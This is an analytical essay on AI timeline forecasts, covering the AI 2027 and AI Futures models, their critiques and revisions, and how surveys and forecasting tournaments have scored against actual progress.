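If training AGI took 10³⁵ operations, 12 orders of magnitude more than GPT-3 took, and effective compute grew by one order of magnitude a year, the wait would be 12 years. Cotra's median forecast was about 2050, and by 2022 she had moved it to 2040.

It may seem hopeless to get a date from such rough guesses, but large errors in the computing can become fairly small errors in the date. Suppose the estimate depends on five independent factors, each with a typical error of one order of magnitude in either direction. Some of the errors will cancel, so the typical error in the total is

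√(1² + 1² + 1² + 1² + 1²) = √5 ≈ 2.2 orders of magnitude.

Suppose a model multiplies five estimates, each of which could be off by an order of magnitude. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the total is uncertain by about 2.2 orders, or a factor of about 170. That moves the date by 4.5 years either way if effective compute grows by half an order a year, and by 2.2 years if it grows by a full order. If all five estimates were too low for the same reason, the total would be off by five orders, which would move the date by five to ten years.

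An error in the growth rate is much worse, because it affects the time needed for every order of magnitude. Growing by twelve orders of magnitude takes 12 years at one order a year and 24 years at half an order a year.

Cotra's biggest mistake was the growth rate. Astral Codex Ten cites a 2025 comparison by John Crox, based on Epoch AI's data, in which effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, because training compute grew 3.6-fold and algorithms became 3 times as efficient. Cotra had been close on spending and prices, but had expected algorithms to improve by only about 30% a year. If they had improved that slowly, effective compute would have grown 4.7-fold a year, and the 12 orders of magnitude would take 18 years instead of just under 12.

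Cotra based her 30% estimate mainly on a study of image recognition, which found that the computing needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months. She assumed that progress towards transformative AI would be slower, because researchers can't directly optimise for something nobody has built. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already found most of the improvements. Cotra had warned that she spent less time on this input than on the other main ones.

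Davidson's 2023 model added the effect of AI automating research, which made the median date about ten years earlier. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) reports that, with newer data on computing and algorithms, Davidson's model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

### The AI 2027 model

By 2025 forecasters could measure progress in coding directly, so they had less need for comparisons with the brain. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) describes the model behind AI 2027, a month-by-month scenario that the AI Futures Project published that April. The model forecasts when an AI company will have a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, 30 times as fast. The company must also be able to run 30 times as many copies as it has engineers, using 5% of its computing power.

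One of the model's two methods extends the trend in METR's time horizons. It uses the horizon for 80% success, which was 15 minutes for the best model in March 2025, and assumes it doubles every 4.5 months. Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of about 250 working hours. That is 1,000 times as long, or ten doublings, which would take 45 months. Lifland chose a horizon of ten working years, mostly because METR's tasks are tidier than real work. At 2,000 hours a year, reaching it would take 16.3 doublings, or 73 months.

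Lifland's 80% range for the threshold ran from one month to 1,200 years. The two ends are nearly 14 doublings apart, which would take more than five years if the doubling time stayed constant.

The model adds about four months for making the AI cheap and fast enough, and subtracts about one because companies have better models than they have released. It also allows for changes in the doubling time and for AI speeding up research.

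The other method starts with RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks on which METR has tested both people and AI. The forecasters estimate when AI will match the best humans on it, then how much progress is needed to get from there to a superhuman coder. These are their median estimates for each gap, in months of progress at the 2024 pace:

| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
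| Completing month-long projects | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Handling large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working from vague instructions without ready-made tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Handling several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Learning an AI company's specialised work | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Becoming cheap and fast enough | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of the medians | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

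Two professional forecasters from FutureSearch, a forecasting company, provided the last column. The "anything else" row allows for steps nobody listed, and Lifland's 80% range for it was 1 to 30 months.

*Comments on AI 2027* quotes a critic who objected that forecasts of this kind have a bad record, because people misjudge what a task requires and discover more gaps once AI has crossed the first ones. The reply was that people had once made this mistake about chess, but that earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from AGI. FutureSearch's article, *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, endorsed the method, but its forecasters' median was 2032, which shows that forecasters who agree on the steps can still differ by years on the date.

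Next comes the research speed-up. In Lifland's median case, AI makes algorithms improve about 1.1 times as fast at the start and 8.5 times as fast by the time the superhuman coder arrives. Halfway there, the multiplier should have been

1 + 0.1 × √(7.5 ÷ 0.1) ≈ 1.9,

but because of a bug, the code calculated

1.1 × √(8.5 ÷ 1.1) ≈ 3.1.

The model treats algorithms as half of AI progress and computing, which AI doesn't speed up, as the other half. At the halfway point, a bug made overall progress about twice as fast as without AI, when it should have been 1.4 times as fast. Lifland and Jurkovic later said the bug had changed the median forecast by about nine months.

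Finally, the model runs thousands of simulations with different inputs, each moving forward day by day until the AI reaches the milestone. The second method correlates the gaps, so a simulation with one unusually large gap tends to have other large ones. This avoids the mistake of treating connected steps as independent.

The resulting medians were earlier than the forecasters' own:

| | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
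| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model, horizon method | 2027 | 2027 | – |
| Model, gaps method | 2028 | 2027 | 2032 |
| Own view | 2030 | 2028 | 2033 |

The forecasters' own views allowed for things outside the models, such as politics and the economy. In the scenario, the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, earlier than any of their own median dates, but 2027 was one of the most likely single years in the models. When a forecast has a long tail of late dates, the most likely year can come well before the median.

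### titotal's critique

In June 2025 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of the model and its code. The main target was the assumption about how the doubling time changes. Lifland gave a 45% chance, and Jurkovic 40%, that each doubling of the time horizon would take 10% less time than the one before, even without AI speeding up research. If the first doubling takes T months, n doublings take

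T × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 10T × (1 − 0.9ⁿ).

This never reaches 10T, however large n gets. If T is 4.5 months, AI passes every possible time horizon threshold, even a trillion years, within 45 months of March 2025, or by the end of 2028.

| Starting horizon | Threshold | Time at a constant pace | Time if each doubling is 10% shorter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 minutes | 250 hours | 45 months | 29 months |
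| 15 minutes | 10 working years | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 10 working years | 234 months | 45 months |

On the accelerating path, an AI that started 60 billion times worse would arrive only eight months later. When a Reddit user ran the full simulation from a starting point of 15 nanoseconds, the median moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still in 2026.

The model stops using this curve at the threshold, so no simulation needs an infinite time horizon. titotal accepted that such a formula could work as a short-term approximation, but wanted evidence for it. That was a fair request, because on this path the date depends more on the 10% than on how capable AI is now. Reaching Lifland's threshold takes 37 months with 10%, 51 with 5%, and 28 with 15%. The April version gave the 10% no uncertainty, and a graph that the forecasters used to publicise the forecast was captioned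 15%.

Lifland and Jurkovic expected the growth of horizons to accelerate because they thought each doubling of task length requires fewer new skills than the last. Someone who can manage a one-month project can probably manage a two-month one, whereas going from one day to two may require learning to plan. They also noted that horizons had been growing faster since 2024. titotal doubted that the first argument applied to language models, which have far fewer examples of long projects to learn from. The recent growth could also have been a one-time change to a faster but steady pace.

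titotal then fitted two accelerating curves to METR's 11 data points. They matched the data about equally well, but one reached an infinite horizon by 2030, when the other had reached only a few months. The past data were therefore of little help in choosing between them.

A better test is to hide some of the data and see which curve predicts it. Epoch AI used this test and found an acceleration in several measures, including time horizons, which it attributed to reasoning models. This supports Lifland and Jurkovic against anyone who expected the old trend to continue, but the arrival of a new kind of model fits a one-time speedup at least as well as it fits doubling times that keep getting shorter.

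titotal also ran the research speed-up backwards. The formula implied that AI progress in 2025 was about two thirds faster than in 2022, although Jurkovic had estimated that AI tools were making algorithms improve only 3–30% faster. And the curve that the write-up fitted to RE-Bench scores never entered the simulation, which used dates the forecasters chose themselves. Lifland said that the curve had informed those choices.

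Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. They agreed that the graph didn't represent the model well, and withdrew one of their arguments for acceleration. But they disagreed that the model should leave out important factors for lack of data, and said it was still the "least bad" one available. Lifland said that anyone who accepted the rest of the model should give superhuman coders more than a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, even if they were very confident that horizons had no built-in acceleration.

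One commenter answered that "least bad" was a poor defence. If the authors pick the curve and the inputs by intuition, the result has some value as evidence of what thoughtful people believe, but it isn't an independent reason to believe it. Another commenter thought the model's real purpose was to check that the scenario didn't contradict known trends. That is the most sensible reading of the 2025 model, though the write-up didn't make this purpose clear.

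Lifland had already revised the model in May after feedback from another reader, Peter Johnson. The median moved from August 2027 to February 2029 with the horizon method, and from December 2028 to March 2030 with the gaps method. A better treatment of diminishing returns to research caused the largest part of the shift, adding 13 months with the horizon method and 8 with the gaps method. Making the 10% uncertain added only one month, so the lack of uncertainty that titotal criticised had hardly affected the median.

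### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced both methods with a single model, the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*. It divides the future into three stages.

The first stage, which ends with the Automated Coder, still uses METR's trend but ties the time horizon to effective compute instead of calendar time. Effective compute and the horizon both grow more slowly if companies can't get enough chips or money, and faster if AI speeds up research.

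In the second stage, AI improves at research taste, which means choosing good experiments and learning from the results. Automated coding helps researchers set up experiments faster, but running the experiments still requires chips. The stage ends when an AI's research taste matches that of the best human researcher, which makes the AI a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR).

The third stage is about how fast AI can improve itself after that. The AI 2027 model had assumed that each doubling of the research speed-up would take about 0.7 times as long as the last. By the same arithmetic as before, an unlimited number of doublings would fit into

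1 ÷ (1 − 0.7) ≈ 3.3

times the length of the first. In the new model's median case, each doubling would take 20% longer than the last if research taste were the only thing improving, so there is no runaway. But doublings got shorter in 38% of the simulations.

With Lifland's median inputs, the superhuman coder moved from January 2027 in the old horizon method to December 2031 in the new model. The authors divide this roughly as follows:

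| Change | Effect on the date |
| --- | --- |
| Less help from AI before the milestone | 2 years later |
| New estimates, mostly for the time horizon trend | 1 year later |
| Slower growth in computing and staff | 1 year later |
| Counting the computing needed for experiments | 1 year later |

AI hadn't suddenly become five years less advanced. The authors say that improvements to the model changed their views more than new evidence did.

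The forecasters' own medians moved less than the model's, partly because they had never fully trusted the old model. Lifland's median for the superhuman coder had been 2030. In December the new model gave late 2030 for the Automated Coder, a somewhat easier milestone, and he adjusted this to mid-2032 to allow for unknown mistakes and a possible shortage of training data. He gave it a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2027 and a 10% chance of arriving after 2085.

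Kokotajlo's version of the model gave 2029 for the Automated Coder and 2030 for SAR. He intuitively expected earlier dates, but he trusted the model more and then added a year to be cautious, so his own medians were 2030 and 2031.

The forecast still depended heavily on the shape of the trend. When Kokotajlo made the time horizon grow at a constant rate and changed nothing else, his date for the Automated Coder moved from 2029 to 2034. Shortening the doubling time to about four months brought it back to 2030. The data couldn't yet show which assumption was right, so he still had to rely on his judgement for much of the forecast.

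A simpler model can show whether a complex model's extra detail affects its forecast. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* mentions a simplified version of the AI Futures Model published by METR researcher Thomas Kwa. His version leaves out research taste and gives a median of about 2032 for the near-complete automation of AI research. This makes it seem less likely that the early 2030s date depends on the original model's many inputs. But both models use similar assumptions about growth in computing and algorithms, so an error in those assumptions could easily make both forecasts wrong.

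### From time horizons to uplift

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) revised the forecasts again in response to new data. METR had changed its task set, and new AI models had kept to the fast trend that began in 2024. Kokotajlo reduced his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland reduced his to 4.5. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

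Shortening the doubling time this much has a big effect when AI is far from the threshold. Ten doublings take 55 months at the old pace and 40 at Kokotajlo's new one. He also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because the model Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at the new pace.

In December, Kokotajlo expected growth to slow because he thought companies had gained a temporary boost by rapidly scaling up reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. That scaling can't continue at the same rate once reinforcement learning takes up most of the computing for training. *METR Time Horizons* made the same argument and predicted a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, but by April there was no sign of a slowdown.

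Although nobody measures coding uplift well, the forecasters gave it more weight than time horizons in August, because they had a clearer idea of how much AI would have to speed up programmers before a company had an Automated Coder.

Kokotajlo began his estimate of how fast uplift grows with surveys of Anthropic's staff, whose answers rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. Uplift minus one therefore grew from 0.25 to 3, or 3.6 doublings of about two months each. He and his colleagues lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months because the company's newest model was unusually far above its earlier trend. He then chose five months, partly because other researchers he respected thought growth was slower.

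Each of these choices changes how long it takes to reach his 20x threshold:

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time of uplift minus one | Time to reach 20x |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2x | 2 months | 8.5 months |
| 2x | 3.5 months | 15 months |
| 2x | 5 months | 21 months |
| 1.04x | 5 months | 44 months |

Kokotajlo's median estimate of the current uplift was 2x, and his lower bound, which came from METR's trial with programmers, was roughly 1.04x. The switch to uplift made the forecast easier to interpret but also more dependent on what AI companies' employees say about their own productivity.

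The August version could also use revenue to estimate when an Automated Coder would arrive. The leading company's yearly revenue had grown about tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities. Each forecaster guessed how much a company would earn when it first had an Automated Coder, and the model calculated when AI would be capable enough to generate that revenue. Revenue is only a rough guide to capability, because a company can also earn more by selling a larger share of its computing power to customers.

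Kokotajlo was struck that estimates based on time horizons, uplift and revenue gave him nearly the same date, and he became somewhat more confident. The agreement deserves only a little weight, because he chose the uncertain inputs for all three and the same model turned them into dates. The forecasters said that, with one exception, they had tried not to look at the results while choosing the inputs, but might still have been biased towards what they already believed.

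By contrast, Brendan Halstead, who joined the forecast in August, lowered his model's probabilities because he thought they were too confident. The model gave the Automated Coder a 70% chance of arriving by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. His own estimates were 60% and 80%.

The August update also made clear that the dates assume AI develops as fast as technically possible. Some forecasters had already been assuming this, although the supporting material implied that they were allowing for government action and other delays.

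### The November revision

The largest revision took less than three months. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, gave even odds that SAR would arrive before 2029. In November, Lifland and colleagues all expected it in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Lifland's median moved from about 2030 to 2027.

The main cause was METR's report on Anthropic, from which they estimated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the fastest version of the August model, Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

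They then tried several ways of forecasting SAR:

| Method | Date for SAR |
| --- | --- |
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste, with no further acceleration | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research work AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per point on Epoch AI's index | July or December 2027 |
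| A simple model by Davidson, assuming that software progress can sustain itself | Some time in 2027 |
| The AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7x speed-up in November | February 2027 |

The first, third and fourth methods rely heavily on recent data from one company, Anthropic. The dates are therefore closer together than they would be if each method had its own evidence, and a mistake about Anthropic's progress could make several of them wrong.

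The forecasters got the February 2027 result by keeping only the simulations that matched METR's estimate. In most of these, AI already had research taste about as good as a typical human researcher's. When the forecasters also required the speed-up to have been only 1.2x in May, the date moved later, because the speed-up had been growing more slowly than in most of these simulations.

Filtering is a reasonable way to learn from data, but it treats 1.7x as a fact, despite the wide range that METR gave for Anthropic's progress. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 4% chance of a speed-up as large as 1.7x, and METR's report is ten times as likely if the speed-up is that large as if it is smaller. The chance rises to

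(0.04 × 10) ÷ (0.04 × 10 + 0.96) ≈ 29%.

To bring it above 50%, the report would have to be more than 24 times as likely. Someone who trusted the August model should therefore have changed their mind a lot, but not completely.

The forecasters had good reason to trust it less, since an outcome to which the model gave less than a 4% chance suggests that the model may be wrong. If it is, the few simulations that happen to match November's speed-up may also be wrong about what comes next. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause but reached no strong conclusions. Their own forecast of "some time in 2027" is closer to the simpler methods than to February, which seems sensible.

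Naam's criticism of benchmark trends applies to these forecasts too. In OpenAI's data on its own work, the length of tasks that AI completed with 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend suggests. If messier work holds research back, SAR will take longer than a forecast based on benchmark progress implies.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that the dates should move earlier but thinks some people are overreacting. He asks why it took a METR report to prompt this reaction when Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the same acceleration for months. He puts the chance of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Without a deliberate slowdown, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028.

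## How well have AI timeline forecasts done so far?

Nobody can score the forecasts for 2027 yet, but people have been predicting dates for human-level AI since 1950, and many of those dates have passed. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala studied 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. They reduced each of these dated predictions to a single middle date and worked out how many years ahead the forecaster was looking.

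More than a third of the predictions Armstrong and Sotala studied put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away. The predictions whose dates had already passed looked much like the ones still open, so there was no visible reason to trust a new forecast of 20 years more than the old ones that had failed. For example, Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, wrote in 1965 that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the suspicion that people predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths, and found no support for it.

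Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding, that experts' predictions were no different from anyone else's, came from a spreadsheet error. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts found the error in 2016, and they agreed. Their sample is also skewed toward earlier dates, because someone who expects AI in 200 years rarely publishes a prediction.

### Asking researchers

Surveys also reach people who would never publish a prediction. In 2016, Grace asked 352 machine learning researchers about 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a bestseller. In 2023, Alexander graded their median dates in *Through a Glass Darkly* and found six too early and six too late. Only one milestone, beating the best humans at the video game Angry Birds, fell outside the researchers' 90% confidence range. They expected AI to write a good high school history essay in 2023, the year Alexander judged that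 it first did.

Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 with mostly new researchers, whose forecasts were far less accurate. By 2023, nine milestones had arrived before their median dates, and none had arrived on time or late. Part of this contrast arises because every median date in the 2022 survey was 2024 or later, so only early arrivals could have been observed by 2023. But the researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of arriving so soon, and a well-calibrated panel should expect at most about three such surprises among 32 milestones.

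Three of the nine had happened before the survey even started. For example, AI beat poker champions in 2019, but the panel of researchers expected this in 2027. ChatGPT, released about three months after the survey ended, accounted for five more, which the panel had expected to take between four and ten years. A single advance in language models produced all five, so they are closer to one mistake than to five separate ones.

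Alexander suspects that people answer with a wait that sounds about right for the difficulty, such as six years for something hard but not impossible, whatever year it is. The two surveys were six years apart, and the typical milestone's predicted date moved three years later, halfway between keeping the date fixed and keeping the wait fixed. If he is right, the 2016 panel was partly lucky, because someone who always says "seven years" will eventually be right.

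Mathematics moved the other way:

| Milestone | 2016 median | 2022 median | Reached by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Match top competitors in the Putnam contest | 2051 | 2027 | 2025 |
| Prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals | 2066 | 2037 | 2026 |

The Putnam is a very hard exam for North American undergraduates. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, on which the best human scored 90. An OpenAI model met the other milestone in 2026 by disproving a central conjecture in discrete geometry. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, counts this result among the year's main evidence on timelines. The 2016 panel's forecasts for the two milestones were therefore about 26 and 40 years too late, respectively, which are much bigger errors than any it made on the milestones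 due by 2023.

The surveys also asked about the final milestone, in two ways:

| Survey | Machines outperform people at every task | Full automation of labour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

Deployment can't explain much of the gap between the columns. Sarma and colleagues say that full automation requires employers to adopt the machines, but the 2016 question about full automation asked only when machines "could be built" to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Grace regarded the two questions as different ways of asking the same thing. One difference is that the full automation question came after a list of particular occupations, which may have made people think of jobs that are hard to automate.

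Because Grace kept the wording the same, the changes over time are more informative than the dates. In the six years to 2022, the date for machines that outperform people at every task hardly moved, while the other date slipped by 26 years. About a year later, after ChatGPT's release, the two dates were 13 and 48 years earlier, respectively. The expected wait for the first fell from 38 years to 24. Such a large reaction to one year of evidence suggests that many of the researchers had not held their earlier views very firmly.

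### Forecasters with a track record

Researchers know about AI but may have little practice at forecasting. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) of 2022 brought the two skills together. Over four months, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, not all of them in AI, made forecasts and tried to persuade each other. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores the 38 questions, out of 172, that had resolved. These are the probabilities that each group gave to what happened in AI:

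| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated how fast AI would progress, the superforecasters by more. On each question, the experts gave the actual outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Multiplying the four ratios would favour the experts by about 65 to 1, but that would repeat the mistake of treating correlated steps as independent. All four results depended on how quickly language models improved, so they are strong evidence about which group predicted that better, but weak evidence about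 which forecasts AI better in general.

The same forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology, so general caution about technology doesn't explain their errors about AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, but the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the two groups' median forecasts were 0.32 million and 0.60 million.

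Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Individuals in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that extends the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much better than a typical individual's, but showed no clear advantage over the rule. This supports the trend methods in timeline models, though only over two or three years.

Prediction sites have a longer record. Alexander cites the forecaster Vasco Grilo's analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, 56 of them about AI. The site's forecasts beat Laplace's rule on both kinds of question, but the improvement was about 30% smaller for AI. AI may be harder to predict than most subjects, or the site may have asked harder questions about it.

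### AI 2027, scored by its authors

The AI 2027 scenario is unusually easy to check because it gives numbers month by month. The AI Futures Project graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 and found that progress on the quantitative measures was at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. In the scenario, a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, it would arrive after 35 months, in March 2028. The scenario also put the leading company three to nine months ahead, but the real gap between the top American companies looked more like zero to two months.

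By November 2026, Lifland and colleagues' score had reversed. They estimate from METR's report on Anthropic that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which the scenario doesn't reach until five months later. In the scenario, AI makes algorithms improve 50% faster by early 2026, which speeds up overall progress by a factor of 1.25 if algorithms account for half of it. One of their November calculations assumes a factor of 1.2 for May 2026. On those numbers, reality was slightly behind the scenario in the spring and well ahead of it by the autumn.

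The result surprised people who follow the field closely. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x this year.

"Five months ahead" is much more exact than the evidence behind it. METR thought that progress at Anthropic could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times its old rate. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the speed-up from AI is between

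1 + 0.8 × 0.3 ≈ 1.2x and 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.6x.

The low end is roughly where the scenario was in early 2026, so it would put reality more than half a year behind. The high end would put reality well over five months ahead. METR also depends on Anthropic's cooperation for access, which has led critics to question how well it can act as a check, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

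### AI 2027, scored by a critic

Naam scores the scenario on a different measure, the length of task that AI can complete with 80% success. A chart published with AI 2027 projected that this length would reach months by now. Naam uses the companies' own data to estimate that it is about nine minutes for real work at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after raising the OpenAI figure to allow for impossible requests and faulty tools. He concludes that the projection was more than 100 times too high.

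OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report from November, gives success rates for two ranges of task length, with agents working on their own. METR's success curve can turn these into lengths. In October, the odds of success fell from 0.85 to 0.54 when tasks became twice as long, so the slope is

β = log₂(0.85 ÷ 0.54) ≈ 0.66.

With the middle of each range at about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the curve gives:

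| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Success on tasks of two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied length at 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied length at 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

OpenAI's published numbers roughly match Naam's 16 minutes, but they also complicate his argument. The length of task that agents complete 50% of the time doubled about every five months, not much slower than on METR's benchmark, while the length they complete 80% of the time hardly grew. Agents got much better at tasks they used to fail, but only a little more reliable at tasks they could already mostly do.

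A curve fitted to two points is unreliable, and 16 minutes lies far outside the range of the data. The kind of work also sometimes matters more than its length. In the same report, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) lists OpenAI's success rates for broader categories from August to October, which range from 69% for communication to 43% for building research infrastructure.

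### Why the same AI gets such different task lengths

Much of the gap comes from whose time is measured. For its 2025 paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR timed people who knew the field but had no context for the particular task. A company's researchers already know their own code. Wiblin suggests that they might work ten times as fast in some cases, and Naam gives the same upper figure. At that speed, a ten-hour task on METR's scale would take one hour inside the company.

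Naam estimates that benchmark-based task lengths are 33 times those at OpenAI. If familiarity explains a factor of ten, a factor of 3.3 remains, which is about 1.7 doublings. At 3.5 months per doubling, in-house work would be six months behind the benchmark. If familiarity explains only a factor of three, the delay is about a year. The 33 is uncertain because nobody measured the benchmark lengths for the newest models directly. Naam estimates them using a rule of thumb that every five points on Epoch AI's index double the task length.

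Benchmark tasks also have clear instructions and results that a computer can check, whereas a researcher's request may be vague or depend on a conversation from last week.

The companies also can't time a person on every request. For a September report with the same title as the November one, OpenAI used an AI classifier to estimate how long each task would take a human and judge whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI left out sessions with an uncertain outcome. Researchers gave the agents harder work as the year went on, which would make the agents' improvement look smaller than it was.

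These points don't make the in-house data worse than the benchmark. In-house tasks are closer to the milestone of automated AI research, and anyone forecasting that milestone should want to know why agents still fail at more than half of them.

The two scores of AI 2027 are compatible because one concerns the speed of progress at Anthropic and the other concerns unsupervised work at OpenAI and Google. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) found no significant overall acceleration in the company's AI research, so the companies may differ. AI can also speed up research without working alone for long. According to OpenAI, people had to intervene at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that succeeded in the first half of 2026. If Anthropic is similar, the scenario underestimated how quickly research would speed up and greatly overestimated how quickly AI would gain the autonomy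 that was supposed to cause it. A forecast that derives the speed-up from autonomy has a problem even when its date looks accurate.

### Errors that recur

The direction of the error has changed over time. Of the dated predictions that Armstrong and Sotala collected, most of those whose dates have passed were too early. Since 2022, forecasts of what language models can do, especially in mathematics, have mostly been too late. Forecasts involving the physical world still tend to be too early. The 2016 panel expected AI to fold laundry as well as the best humans by about 2021, and the 2022 panel moved that to 2027. No single correction, such as adding five years, would have improved all of these forecasts.

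Forecasters also react to the mood around them. Wiblin says he made a video about why experts' timelines were getting longer, and the mood reversed as he finished it. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" and thought it would take a decade to make them work. Two months later he described them as a powerful alien tool. Yet the index Wiblin trusts most had been rising at about the same fast rate since September 2024. The AI Futures Project moved its dates later in December 2025 and earlier in every update since, though it gave reasons each time.

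Forecast ranges have also been too narrow. Eight milestones arrived before the earliest dates in the 2022 panel's ranges, and the AI Futures Project's August model assigned less than a 4% chance to the speed-up that the project accepted in November.

Changing definitions make these forecasts harder to score. The AI Futures Project has moved its main forecast from the superhuman coder to the Automated Coder and then to SAR, for sensible reasons, but someone who remembers only "AI 2027" could count any of them as a success. OpenAI announced in late 2025 that it would have an automated research intern by September 2026, and says it met this goal. It defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Two months later, its agents were completing only 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks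 on their own. OpenAI's claim and the 35% figure can both be true, because "can" doesn't specify a success rate and "under human direction" allows a lot of help.

### The few forecasts that stated their steps

Nearly every forecast scored so far is of a final date or a benchmark result, so the scores can't show whether listing steps helps. The XPT is a small exception because its participants forecast two inputs that timeline models use: the cost of the largest training run and the efficiency of algorithms. Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute put these forecasts into Epoch's Direct Approach, a model that estimates when companies can afford enough computing for transformative AI.

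| | Superforecasters | Experts | Epoch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cost of the largest training run | $35 million (2024) | $60 million (2024) | $60 million (2023) |
| Yearly growth in spending | 6–11% | 6–20% | 34–91% |
| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | 1.2–1.6x | 1.4–1.7x | 1.6–4.5x |
| Median date from the model | 2065 | 2052 | 2036 |
| Chance by 2070 from the model | 53% | 65% | 76% |
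| Chance by 2070 when asked directly | 3.75% | 16% | – |

Both groups' forecasts were too low for both inputs. Stanford's AI Index estimated that the computing for Gemini Ultra, which Google announced in December 2023, cost $191 million, more than five times what the superforecasters had predicted for a year later. Algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year, although the tournament asked about image recognition, where progress may be slower. Both errors push the date in the same direction, so they don't cancel out.

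The last two rows differ even more. The superforecasters' own inputs imply a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070, fourteen times the chance they gave when asked directly. The direct question counted AI as transformative only if the world economy grew by more than 15% in a year, which requires AI to be widely used as well as trained. The superforecasters may have considered the extra steps needed for wide use, or they may simply have distrusted the model. Without a list of their steps, nobody can tell which explanation is right or which step to correct.

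Short-term results don't settle who is right about the long term either. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their views on long-term risks. The next XPT questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. A "yes" would favour the experts by nine to one, while a "no" would favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91.
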